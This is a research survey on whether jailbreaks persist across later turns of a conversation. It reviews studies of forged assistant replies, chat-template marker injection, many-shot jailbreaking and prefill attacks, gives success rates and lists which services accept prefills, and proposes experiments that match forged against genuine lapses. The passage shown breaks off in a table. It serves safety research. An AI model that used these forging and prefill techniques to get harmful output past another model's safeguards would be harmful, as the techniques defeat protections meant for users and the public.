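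### Newer models and longer conversations

Most multi-turn attack studies can't fill this gap, because they stop at the first success. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Three of its four jailbreaks succeeded in the first round, and those conversations ended there. Li and colleagues also stop once a reply complies fully. They replace earlier refusals in the stored history with harmless substitute replies, so their conversations contain fabricated turns and can't serve as the genuine-jailbreak condition.

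Some studies continue past the first success, but a persistence measure has to separate the later turns from the earlier ones. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to talk four other models into answering harmful requests over five turns. For all four, the median successful attack worked on the first turn. They warn that most later turns therefore come after a success, and that averages over whole conversations mix the persuasion that achieved the jailbreak with whatever the attacker said afterwards. To study persuasion, they count only the turns up to the first success.

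Measuring how long a jailbreak lasts requires the turns that follow it, but conversations with a trained attacker model are a poor source of them. Training rewards the attacker for its best single turn and discounts later ones, so after a full success on the first turn, it gets no more reward for succeeding again. If the target model then refuses, it may have recovered, or the attacker may have stopped making good requests. Using a fixed list of follow-up requests avoids this problem.

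In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed much longer conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or weapons construction. They sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and goal, and a safety classifier scored every reply, including those after the first unsafe one.

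The share of safe replies fell from 85 to 100% at the start to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the fifty-first. It kept falling even in stretches where the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful than before. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation's history matters, though they caution that a message that looks safe can still be an indirect attempt at the harmful goal.

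These averages can't show how long a lapse lasts. If 30% of replies are safe at the end, the model may have become permanently unsafe in 70% of the conversations, or it may be alternating between safe and unsafe replies in all of them. Persistence is strong in the first case and may be absent in the second. Salmani and Lewis could distinguish the two by comparing how often an unsafe reply follows another unsafe reply with how often one follows a safe reply at the same depth. Even then, the user's repetition could explain part of the pattern, and they say their design doesn't separate its effect from the influence of earlier replies.

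None of these 2026 studies reports an excess after a first lapse. The best estimates of persistence on unrelated requests still come from models released in 2023 and early 2024.

### The jailbreak is still in the conversation

The original jailbreak stays in the model's input for any follow-up sent in the same conversation. If the jailbreak tells the model to ignore its rules from now on, the model may give a second harmful answer only because it is still following that instruction, and its first reply may have no effect.

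The high rates after AutoDAN could be an example of this. AutoDAN builds on hand-written jailbreaks, which often set up a general scenario, whereas GCG optimises its string for a particular request. But later requests succeeded no more often after failed AutoDAN prompts than after other failed attacks. This is some evidence against the prompts alone explaining the high rates, though the failed prompts may have been weaker than the successful ones, and the model's refusal may have counteracted them.

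Deleting the whole history would show whether it matters, but wouldn't separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of the reply. One way to separate them is to replace the jailbreak with the same harmful request in plain words and keep the model's reply. If the excess remains, the reply can sustain rule-breaking without the jailbreak. If it disappears, the jailbreak was necessary, either alone or together with the reply. The opposite test keeps the jailbreak and replaces the compliant reply with a refusal or a harmless answer. Any excess that remains must come from the jailbreak.

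The jailbreak and the model's reply to it may both contribute. Suppose a model answers 40% of second requests after a genuine lapse, 15% when the reply remains but the jailbreak is removed, and 5% in new conversations. The reply is then enough to produce 10 of the 35 points above the new-conversation rate, and the other 25 depend on the jailbreak being present. The 10 points may overstate what the reply contributes in the original conversation. With the jailbreak removed, the model appears to have answered a plain harmful request, which is stronger evidence of a permissive speaker than answering a clever jailbreak.

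## Forging complete past replies

Researchers can also study a compliant reply without the jailbreak that would normally produce it by writing the reply by hand. Most of the evidence on forged replies comes from papers about attacks. The researchers wanted to get harmful answers out of models and had little reason to ask why a forgery worked, so they often left out the comparisons that would explain it or changed other things at the same time.

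Each choice in how a reply is forged and presented limits what the result can show. The reply can contain a full answer or only an offer to help, and it can be about the next request or something else. Researchers can place it in an assistant turn or inside a user's message, and can use it alone or with a hundred others.

### An offer to help

Russinovich and Salem call their method the Context Compliance Attack. In the forged reply, the assistant discusses a sensitive subject, says it is ready to provide the restricted details, and asks whether the user wants them. The user then only has to answer yes.

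They tried this on 18 models with 11 tasks, which ranged from a recipe for ricin to a profanity-filled rant about inflation. A model counted as completing a task if at least one of five tries succeeded. Both Llama 3.1 models completed all 11, OpenAI's o1 completed six, and the two Llama 2 models completed none.

A forged reply that only offers to help gives the model no answer to copy, so the model has to supply the harmful details itself. Such an offer can therefore test whether apparent willingness is enough to cause a lapse. It is a poor stand-in for a genuine lapse, in which the model has already given an answer.

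Russinovich and Salem report no results for the same tasks without the forgery. Some of the tasks are mild, and a model might well write a fight scene or a rant without the forged offer, so the success counts can't show how much the offer added.

### A full answer or an outline

In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) planted replies with actual content. They used a model with its refusals removed to reword a harmful request so that it sounded legitimate, answer it, and write a follow-up on the same subject. In one version, the planted answer was complete and the follow-up asked for something further, such as another method. In the other, the answer was only an outline and the follow-up asked for the details.

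The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, on requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave the model's answer the top harmfulness score of five. With up to three forged conversations per request, forging complete answers succeeded 94.8% of the time on average, and forging outlines 89.1%. The best of nine rival attacks averaged 82.8%, 12 points below the complete-answer version, but the gap was much smaller on some models. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its characters, came within a point of the complete-answer version on three of the eight.

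Miao and colleagues also took the attack apart, this time with one try per request:

| What the model received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, complete forged answer, follow-up | 78.7% |
| The same without the first request | 75.6% |
| The same three texts in one user message, without role labels | 74.8% |
| The same three texts in one user message, with role labels | 74.6% |
| Reworded request, forged outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
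| Plain harmful request, complete forged answer, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| Reworded request, a line of agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |
| Plain harmful request, forged outline, follow-up | 29.9% |

Miao and colleagues added the forged answer and the follow-up to the reworded request, which raised success by about 30 points. They credit the forged answer, but the follow-up could account for some of the gain because they added both at once. A better control would keep the follow-up and replace the forged answer with a harmless reply of the same length.

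Planting an outline is a more informative test than planting a complete answer, because a model that has just read a complete answer can score highly by rewording it. GPT-4o's outputs shared few longer phrases with the planted answers, but Miao and colleagues point out that paraphrasing would also produce low overlap. With an outline, the model must supply the details, and success was only about five points lower.

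The line of agreement did worse than the reworded request on its own, which seems to conflict with the Context Compliance Attack. It probably did worse because the follow-up no longer made sense. In the Context Compliance Attack, the user's "yes" answers the assistant's question. Here the follow-up was apparently the one written for a complete answer, so it could ask for an alternative to a method the assistant had never described. When the conversation is incoherent, a failed forgery is weak evidence about whether an offer is enough.

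Character inference predicts more success after a plain harmful request than after a reworded one, because answering a plain request is stronger evidence of a permissive speaker. Instead, success fell by more than 20 points on average, and from 78.5% to 20.0% on GPT-4.1. This counts against the simplest version of the account but does not refute it, because Miao and colleagues also wrote a new forged answer and follow-up to suit the plain request, and a moderation tool rated the new texts as more toxic. The model may have refused because the text was more openly harmful.

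### An assistant turn or a user's message

An experimenter with API access can put the forged reply in an assistant turn. Someone without that access can paste a whole dialogue into the user's message, with ordinary labels for each speaker. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method for chat websites, in which the attacker types the chat template's markers into the message. If the service passes the markers on unchanged, the model receives the same sequence as it would after a real exchange.

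Researchers can test whether the assistant marker itself contributes to a jailbreak by comparing the same words in an assistant turn and in a user's message. Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, expect the marker to contribute a lot. Their "asymmetric safety alignment" hypothesis is that safety training teaches models to scrutinise what users ask but not to doubt text marked as their own. They put a harmful instruction in a forged assistant turn and followed it with a harmless go-ahead from the user.

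They tried this on one model, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that generates images. They say it succeeded far more often than attacks through the user's message, but they publish only sample images, without success rates. They also don't report moving the same instruction between the two roles, so their paper doesn't test the hypothesis.

In one such test, included in the table above, Miao and colleagues moved the forged exchange into a single user message, and average success fell by only about four points. The effect varied between models. When the labels were also removed, success fell from 69% to 56% on Llama 3 8B but rose from 82% to 86% on QwQ-32B.

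Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, found a much larger difference. They ran an automated search for forged conversations that worked on four open models, with up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests. They then compared three ways of presenting the results:

| Format | Nearly complete harmful answer or worse | Most harmful score only |
|---|---|---|
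| Final request alone | 37.5% | 9% |
| Whole conversation in one user message | 73.5% | 29% |
| Whole conversation as separate turns | 97.5% | 90% |

The search probably exaggerates the advantage of separate turns. It tried every conversation in that format and favoured the ones that worked, so the conversations were already suited to separate turns. A fair comparison would need a separate search for each format. Putting everything into one message also demotes any system text to user text, so the formats differ in more than the assistant marker.

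The search also rewords the final request, which can make a model more likely to answer it even without the forged turns. The open model gpt-oss-120B gave a nearly complete answer to none of the 50 original requests, but to 48% of the final requests when they were sent alone. An experimenter who used the original requests as the baseline would mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of the forged turns.

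Both studies found some advantage for separate turns on average, as Duan and Qian would expect. But in Miao and colleagues' test, most of the effect remained without the assistant marker. That is hard to explain by character inference, unless the model recognized the style of the text and took it for its own. The model might also have been doing something that requires no inference about the speaker, such as elaborating on an answer already in the context.

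### One reply or many

A single forged reply is the closest counterpart to a single genuine lapse. It also avoids the problem in the two-speaker example, where three replies were enough to hide a difference between forged and genuine ones. Planting many replies helps measure how the effect grows with their number.

This question goes back to many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and then asks the question that matters. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Anil and colleagues found a regular relationship between the number of examples and the probability of the harmful answer, and the later paper replicated it on Llama 3.1 8B. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

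−ln P = C × n^(−α)

P is the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. If C = 20 and α = 0.5, for example, then with 16 examples the left side equals 5 and P is 0.7%. P rises to 8% with 64 examples and 29% with 256. A smooth curve can therefore look like a sudden failure, because the attack seems useless until P is large enough to notice. P is also not the attack's success rate, since a judge would count many different harmful answers and P covers only one.

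The curve shows that earlier replies can influence a model even if it didn't write them, and that more replies have more influence. It doesn't show that the model is imitating them, because further examples are also further evidence that the speaker is permissive. Keeping the number of examples fixed and changing their content would be more revealing. If a hundred full answers to harmless questions raised the success rate nearly as much as a hundred harmful answers, the model would probably be picking up a habit of answering rather than inferring a bad character.

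The examples in a many-shot attack can also be about different subjects from the final question. The attack then succeeds only if the model carries something over from one subject to another, which Miao and colleagues' attack does not require. To test whether a lapse spreads to other subjects, an experimenter should therefore plant a reply on a different subject from the final question.

Later tests of many-shot jailbreaking gave less regular results. *PANDAS* (2025), a paper on a strengthened version of the attack, reports that success did not consistently rise with the number of examples. One explanation it offers is that developers may have trained models against attacks with particular numbers of examples. The highest success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B also differed by 48 points between two standard sets of harmful requests, so researchers can't use results from different sets to compare how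 success changes with the number of examples.

Miao and colleagues compared their attack with nine others, including many-shot jailbreaking, which had an average success rate of 6.7% and never succeeded on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted 128 examples for most models and 16 for the two Llama 3 models, which can't process prompts that long. In the same study, a single forged exchange succeeded far more often, but it also matched the request's subject, and the request was reworded. Miao and colleagues suggest that long lists of openly harmful examples are more likely to set off safety filters.

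Short forged conversations still worked on some newer models in 2026. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 of the most harmful conversations from their search against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave nearly complete harmful answers, or worse, to 70% of them, compared with 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A forged promise never to refuse

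If character inference is right, a forged reply could work without answering anything harmful, as long as it suggests a permissive speaker. Meng and colleagues' attack contains a rough test of this. They replaced the system text with an instruction to answer every question and planted two exchanges in which the assistant says it would never refuse. Next came the harmful request, a forged, unsatisfactory answer, and a user message that complained about the answer and asked the model to try again.

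The attack has two designs. In the first, the forged answer is only an agreeable opening sentence. In the second, the harmful request is hidden in a word-substitution task, and the forged answer is a botched attempt at the task. Meng and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured success with a single try:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, complete | 2.5% | 57.1% | 90.6% |
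| Without the promises | 0.2% | 36.5% | 89.8% |
| Without the new system text | 0.0% | 1.0% | 86.9% |
| Second design, complete | 46.7% | 60.2% | 28.7% |
| Without the promises | 46.5% | 59.0% | 29.1% |
| Without the new system text | 44.8% | 50.2% | 21.3% |

The promises made a large difference only in the first design on Llama 3 8B. They may have made little difference elsewhere because the new system text already included an instruction to answer everything. A better test would insert the promises without the new system text.

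On Llama 3 8B, the first design almost never worked without that text, even though all the forged turns were still there. The attack's overall success rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of forged replies alone.

Results also varied widely across the ten models that Meng and colleagues tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first design never succeeded in a single try, while the second did so 65.4% of the time. On Gemma 2 9B, the first design beat the second by more than 60 percentage points. An experimenter who tried one forgery on one model could easily conclude that forged replies do nothing, or that they nearly always work.

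### Editing a real conversation

Researchers who write the entire history have no genuine conversation to compare it with. If they instead let a real conversation run and then change one reply, the unedited version can serve as the control. Two attack studies did something close to this.

In *Jigsaw Puzzles*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024; not the team behind *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*) split harmful questions into harmless-looking fragments and sent one per turn. They told the model to put the question together and answer it when the user said "Begin". Sometimes a model refused as soon as it had the last fragment. The researchers then replaced the refusal with the single word "Begin.", as if the assistant were inviting the user to continue, and carried on.

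They used two measures of success. Each of 189 questions had five attempts, and the attempt rate is the share of all 945 attempts that worked. The question rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the five attempts worked. The published figures average three runs of the whole experiment:

| Model | Attempt rate, unedited | Attempt rate, edited | Question rate, unedited | Question rate, edited |
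|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.81% | 86.28% | 89.42% | 97.71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.70% | 54.53% | 84.83% | 84.30% |
| GPT-4 | 93.65% | 95.66% | 99.65% | 99.12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.63% | 88.01% | 95.77% | 96.47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.88% | 86.81% | 99.12% | 99.47% |

The attempt rate is the better measure of the edit's effect, because the question rate is close to its maximum. The two rates also show that attempts failed much more often on some questions than on others. If every attempt on GPT-4o had the same independent 66.81% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed for 99.6% of questions, but the actual figure was 89.42%.

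Only GPT-4o changed by more than about two points. The researchers edited a conversation only if the model refused at that step, and the other models may have refused less often. For the same reason, GPT-4o's overall gain of 19 points is probably smaller than the effect on the conversations they edited. Some of that gain could also have come from giving the model another chance to answer, if unedited conversations stopped at the refusal.

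This edit removes a refusal instead of adding a lapse, so it tests whether refusals persist. The GPT-4o result suggests that they can, as do the low success rates after failed attacks in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*. The GPT-4o result doesn't favour either account, because a refusal is both a pattern to continue and evidence of a strict speaker. The replacement text, "Begin.", also isn't completely neutral, because it implies that the assistant is willing to go on.

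Yang, Qu and colleagues also compared live conversations with pre-written ones, which they sent as a single input containing typical replies from earlier runs. GPT-4o's attempt rate was 66.81% in the live version and 17.57% in the pre-written one. For the other four models, the difference was about eight percentage points or less. This resembles a comparison of genuine and transplanted replies, but the replies are harmless acknowledgements, and the format also changed. Format is the more likely cause of GPT-4o's drop, because its rate was also low (10.86%) when the researchers sent all the fragments at once with no replies.

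*Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAF, a method that edits the target's answers as well as its refusals. An attacking model leads the target through a series of questions towards a harmful goal. If the target keeps refusing a question, GRAF deletes the question and the refusal from the history. If the target answers, the attacking model removes any safety warnings and rewrites the rest as a smooth reply, so the history contains the target's information in the attacking model's words.

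Tang and colleagues tested the edits on 50 HarmBench requests, both alone and together with a feature that revises the remaining questions after each reply:

| Model | Change from the edits alone | Change when questions are also revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +8 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4o | +4 points | +4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −2 points | +14 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8 points | +4 points |
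| Llama 3.1 8B | +14 points | +6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4 points | +4 points |

With 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points, so even the largest change is seven requests and could be chance. But success rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by about six points on average, so the edits probably have a small effect.

Character inference predicts that removing the warnings would have such an effect. However, GRAF also deletes refusals and changes the style of the answers, and either could be responsible. An experiment could isolate the effect of the warnings by having the attacking model rewrite every answer in the same way but leave the warnings in half of them.

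### From a lapse to persistence

The Context Compliance Attack, the Dialogue Injection Attack and Response Attack show that forged turns can produce a lapse, and Response Attack gives some evidence that the forged exchange adds to the effect of rewording. All three score the answer to the harmful request that the forged conversation was built around. They don't follow it with plain requests on other subjects, so they don't measure persistence. The only comment on persistence in the three papers is Russinovich and Salem's unquantified remark about related topics.

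The studies of these three attacks also lack a condition that starts from a genuine lapse. *Jigsaw Puzzles* and GRAF include unedited conversations containing the model's own replies, but neither study replaces a real lapse with a forged one and follows both versions with the same new request.

Miao and colleagues' materials would make a good starting point for that experiment. Their reworded requests, sent alone, drew a top-scoring harmful answer 48.5% of the time, and each of those answers is a real lapse by the model. They also have forged answers to the same requests. An experimenter could place either the real or the forged answer after the same reworded request, then add a plain request on an unrelated subject. The baseline would be that plain request asked in a new conversation.

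## Writing only the opening of the current reply

An experimenter can write only the first few words of the current reply, called a prefill, and let the model finish it. The software opens the assistant's turn, adds the planted words and leaves the turn open, so the model's next token continues the planted sentence. A forged past reply, by contrast, is normally followed by an end marker, a new user message and a new assistant marker.

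Chat models usually refuse at the start of a reply. A model can still do so after a forged past turn, because it writes the new reply from the beginning. A prefill supplies the beginning, so the model can refuse only by breaking off an answer it seems to have begun.

### Why the first words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose h is a harmful answer to request x, and h₁ is its first token. The probability of the whole answer is then:

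P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can reduce this to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. In that extreme case, the model never gives the harmful answer when it writes the whole reply, but always gives it when someone else supplies the first token.

Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write sample replies for training don't naturally write ones that start with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. When the model learns from scores on its own replies, it soon refuses from the first word, so it rarely produces harmful continuations that could be penalized.

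Qi and colleagues tested this on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers prefilled its reply with an apologetic refusal. Imitation easily explains the drop, since text that apologises for withholding instructions rarely goes on to give them.

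They then tried the reverse. They took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the chat version of Llama 2 the first few tokens and let it continue. They repeated the test after giving the model extra training in recovering from such openings:

| Tokens supplied | Attack success, original model | Attack success, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
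| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Without a prefill, the original model's rate of harmful replies was close to zero, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens. But even with a 40-token prefill, 43% of the original model's replies were not harmful. Its safety training must have influenced its replies beyond the opening, unless many of the continuations were too poor for the judge to count as harmful.

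The argument also applies to some attacks that work through the user's message. GCG typically searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, so a lapse that the model itself produces under GCG may depend on its first words as much as a lapse with a prefilled opening does.

### Training a model to stop partway

For the recovery training, Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. The training also cut GCG's success on a standard set of requests from 65.6% to 19.0%, which supports the idea that GCG relies on the opening of the reply.

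The protection weakens as the planted text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled replies with long harmful passages written by a GPT model they had trained to misbehave. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests, while a version with recovery training refused 47 to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

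These figures may miss some recoveries. The researchers searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, so they would count a model as not having refused if it stopped later or steered the answer toward harmless content.

A newer method, which trains in stages, seems to suppress unsafe text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the strength of this suppression at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, the score averaged 3.3 across three models with a standard method and 9.0 with staged training. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefills to this deeper suppression. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other effects of staged training.

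Recovery training also makes a failed prefill harder to interpret. The model may have learned to follow harmful text with a refusal, without inferring anything about the speaker. Someone who didn't know about the training might mistake the refusal for evidence that the prefill failed to change the model's idea of the assistant's character.

### How often prefills work

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six providers. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each, on 179 requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An attempt counted as successful only if two judge models both scored it as harmful enough. The judges received the request and the model's continuation but not the prefill, so the prefill's own words couldn't count towards success.

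The most effective kind of prefill for each model succeeded 74% of the time on GLM-4.7 and over 90% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120B and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was more resistant, at about 32%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

When Struppek and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of the 115 attempts worked, success approached 100% for nearly all of these models and reached 75% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. This is weak evidence of how effective any one prefill is, because even a weak one is likely to work at least once in so many tries. The researchers therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once.

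*Sockpuppetting* (2026) used only three simple prefills and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. The success rates were 22% for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3 8B. Gemma 7B is the oldest of the three, so newer models aren't necessarily better at resisting prefills.

The content of the prefill matters a great deal. These are average success rates across six models in the study by Struppek and colleagues:

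| Planted opening | Average success |
|---|---|
| A general promise to help | 19.6% |
| A promise to help that names the request | 47.1% |
| A made-up scholarly reference on the subject | 67.5% |
| Text imitating an internal system message | 73.7% |

Opening the reply with a scholarly reference worked much better than opening it with a promise to help, even though only the promise explicitly expresses willingness. This is perhaps because an explanation of the subject follows so naturally from a reference. The result fits local continuation better than character inference, although someone who has begun citing sources on a forbidden subject has arguably shown willingness too.

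### Prefilling a model that reasons first

In models that reason before answering, a prefill can go at the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in their answers.

Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the harmful material in the reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. That makes sense for measuring misuse, but it could ruin a persistence experiment. If the software drops old reasoning from the history, the model's next turn will follow a refusal, even though the attack was recorded as a success. An experimenter should score the reasoning and the answer separately and check which of them the model receives at the next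 turn.

With gpt-oss-120B, prefills in the reasoning succeeded at least once on only 25% of requests. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, that figure rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also made the model worse at ordinary work. With almost every kind of prefill, its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%.

A lapse that skips the reasoning may therefore be a poor match for a genuine one. Also, if the model reasons normally at the next turn and refuses, the refusal could be due mostly to the reasoning rather than the new turn. The baseline requests need the same reasoning setting as the second request, and it helps to run the second request both with and without reasoning.

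### What a fresh start changes

Zhang and colleagues restored refusals in the middle of a harmful reply by inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant turn and letting the model write up to 20 more tokens. This raised refusal rates above 95% on most well-trained models, however long the prefill was. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely refused after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time even after 500.

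A simple classifier could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy using the models' internal activity at the inserted marker. It was consistently less accurate using the activity at the last word of the reply. The models' internal activity seems to encode that the text is harmful, but this affects the output mainly at the point where refusals usually start.

Simple versions of imitation and character inference don't easily explain this result. Five hundred tokens of harmful instructions give the model a long pattern to continue and strong evidence that the speaker is permissive, yet a few formatting tokens were enough to make it refuse again. Both accounts need to include a strong tendency to refuse at the start of a turn, whatever came before.

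However, the inserted marker only partly substitutes for a new turn. The user has said nothing new, so the model is still answering the same harmful request. Two assistant openings in a row are also unusual, and the second may prompt the model to correct itself. In Miao and colleagues' results, more than half of the follow-ups succeeded after a complete forged answer to a plain harmful request, which suggests that a real turn boundary protects less than the marker does.

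### A two-step test

A harmful reply from a prefilled model doesn't show that the lapse will persist, because the model may just be finishing the sentence it was given. To test persistence, researchers need to send a second request.

The experimenter first sends a plainly worded harmful request, prefills a short opening to the reply and lets the model finish it. A judge scores the part the model wrote. The experimenter then closes the turn and sends a plainly worded harmful request on a different subject, which the model answers without a prefill. Persistence is again the excess over the rate in new conversations.

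Suppose 60 of 100 prefilled replies are harmful, and the model answers the second request after six of those 60, or 10%. If it answers 2% of the same requests in new conversations, persistence is eight percentage points, even though the prefill worked 60% of the time.

Results for Llama 2 7B suggest that the real gap could be this large. Up to 57% of its prefilled replies were harmful in the test by Qi and colleagues, whereas in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* it answered about 10% of unrelated requests after a GCG lapse. The comparison is rough because the requests, judges and attacks differed. Qi, Zhang, Struppek and their colleagues did not send a second request after the prefilled reply, so their results don't show how often a model would answer one.

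The two-step design has two advantages over the usual comparison. The user's first message contains no jailbreak that could still affect the model's response to the second request. The model also writes nearly all of the compliant reply itself, so the reply should be closer to its own style than one written entirely by another model.

The planted opening is still in the history, though, and might influence the second reply directly. For example, a promise to answer everything could act as a standing instruction. To test for this, the experimenter can delete the planted words before sending the second request and keep the rest of the first reply. Short, bland openings work best because the reply still makes sense without them. They also leave the model to write any harmful content itself.

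Prefills that fail to produce a harmful answer are a useful control. If the experimenter samples several continuations from the same request and opening, some may be harmful and others may become refusals. The experimenter can then send the same second request after each. If the model answers it equally often after harmful answers and after refusals, the harmful answers contributed nothing, and any increase over the rate in new conversations must come from the first request or the opening. A difference would be harder to interpret, because a refusal can also make later refusals more likely. Replacing some of the replies with neutral text would help separate the two effects.

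### What Anthropic reports about its models

Anthropic uses "prefill" for both an unfinished reply that the model has to complete (a partial-turn prefill) and a complete forged reply earlier in the conversation (a full-turn prefill). Here the word means only the partial-turn kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model, released in June. It describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 also more readily continues planted text in which it appears to have misbehaved on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute found the same in its own tests. On full-turn prefills, Mythos 5 did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview but about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

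Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5, so these findings don't transfer directly to Fable 5, the version on general release, which has the same weights but extra safeguards. In a limited evaluation, Fable 5 was generally less vulnerable to misuse than Anthropic's other recent public models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though the rates are low in absolute terms. Its scores can't be compared with those for Mythos 5 because Anthropic changed the model that carries out the tests. The company has since released newer models, so neither card describes its latest systems.

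The scores come from an automated audit in which one AI model investigates another. For each model under test, the investigator runs about 2,900 sessions based on some 1,450 scenarios. Its techniques include planting assistant turns, and a judge model rates the behaviour that follows. A session gets a score for full-turn prefills only if the investigator used a prefill in some way.

The audit can show that one model behaves worse than another after planted turns, but it doesn't measure how much the planted turns contributed. The investigator can choose different text for different models, and Anthropic doesn't report matched sessions without the planted turns. A model might also score well because it noticed that the text was planted.

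### Where prefills are still possible

According to Anthropic, partial-turn prefill has not been generally available to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. Kien Do (2026), a software developer at TrendAI Research, collected the rules for other services from their documentation, developer forums and his own tests:

| Service | Is a prefill accepted? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own interface | Not since Claude 4.6 |
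| OpenAI's own interface | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | No, for the DeepSeek and Llama models tested |
| Google Vertex AI | Depends on the model: yes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, no for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Yes |
| Common software for running open models | Yes, by default |

Among the models that accepted prefills, attack success ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are much lower than those Struppek and colleagues found, but Do's tests were different. They consisted of requests for malicious code and attempts to extract hidden system text, and he also counted each attempt separately. The most effective variants combined a prefill with a forged earlier exchange in which the assistant agreed to drop its restrictions, so their success rates don't show the effect of the prefill alone.

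Do recommends rejecting any request whose last message is marked as the assistant's. This rule stops prefills but not forged past replies, because those come before a user message. Bedrock, for instance, requires only that the last turn come from the user, according to its error message. Developers can still supply earlier assistant messages, so an outside researcher can plant complete past replies in a conversation with a recent Claude model. The researcher would generally need an open model for the two-step test.

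Even if a service accepts a prefill, the model may not receive it as one. In one of Do's examples, the prefill was the start of a block of structured data, but GPT-4o on Azure started a new block instead of continuing it. The server may have closed the prefilled message and opened a new assistant turn, which would make the prefill a forged past reply. An experimenter can check for this with a harmless prefill that stops mid-word. If the model reliably completes the word, the turn was still open.

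## Matching fabricated replies to genuine ones

A prefilled lapse contains both the experimenter's words and the model's. To find out whether authorship matters, an experimenter needs lapses that the model wrote unaided, fabricated lapses that resemble them in every other respect, and the same new request after each.

### Seven histories from one lapse

The experimenter builds seven histories from each genuine lapse. After each history, the experimenter sends the same plainly worded harmful request, on a different subject from the first, and samples the model's answer several times.

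| History | What it contains | Compare it with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before the new request | | |
| Genuine | The jailbreak and the model's own reply | None | Total persistence |
| Neutral prompt | The first request in plain words, then the same reply | Genuine | The jailbreak's contribution |
| Another model | The jailbreak, then another model's answer to it | Genuine | Authorship, plus any differences that matching has missed |
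| Paraphrase | The jailbreak, then the model's reply in new words | Genuine | Wording, with the information held constant |
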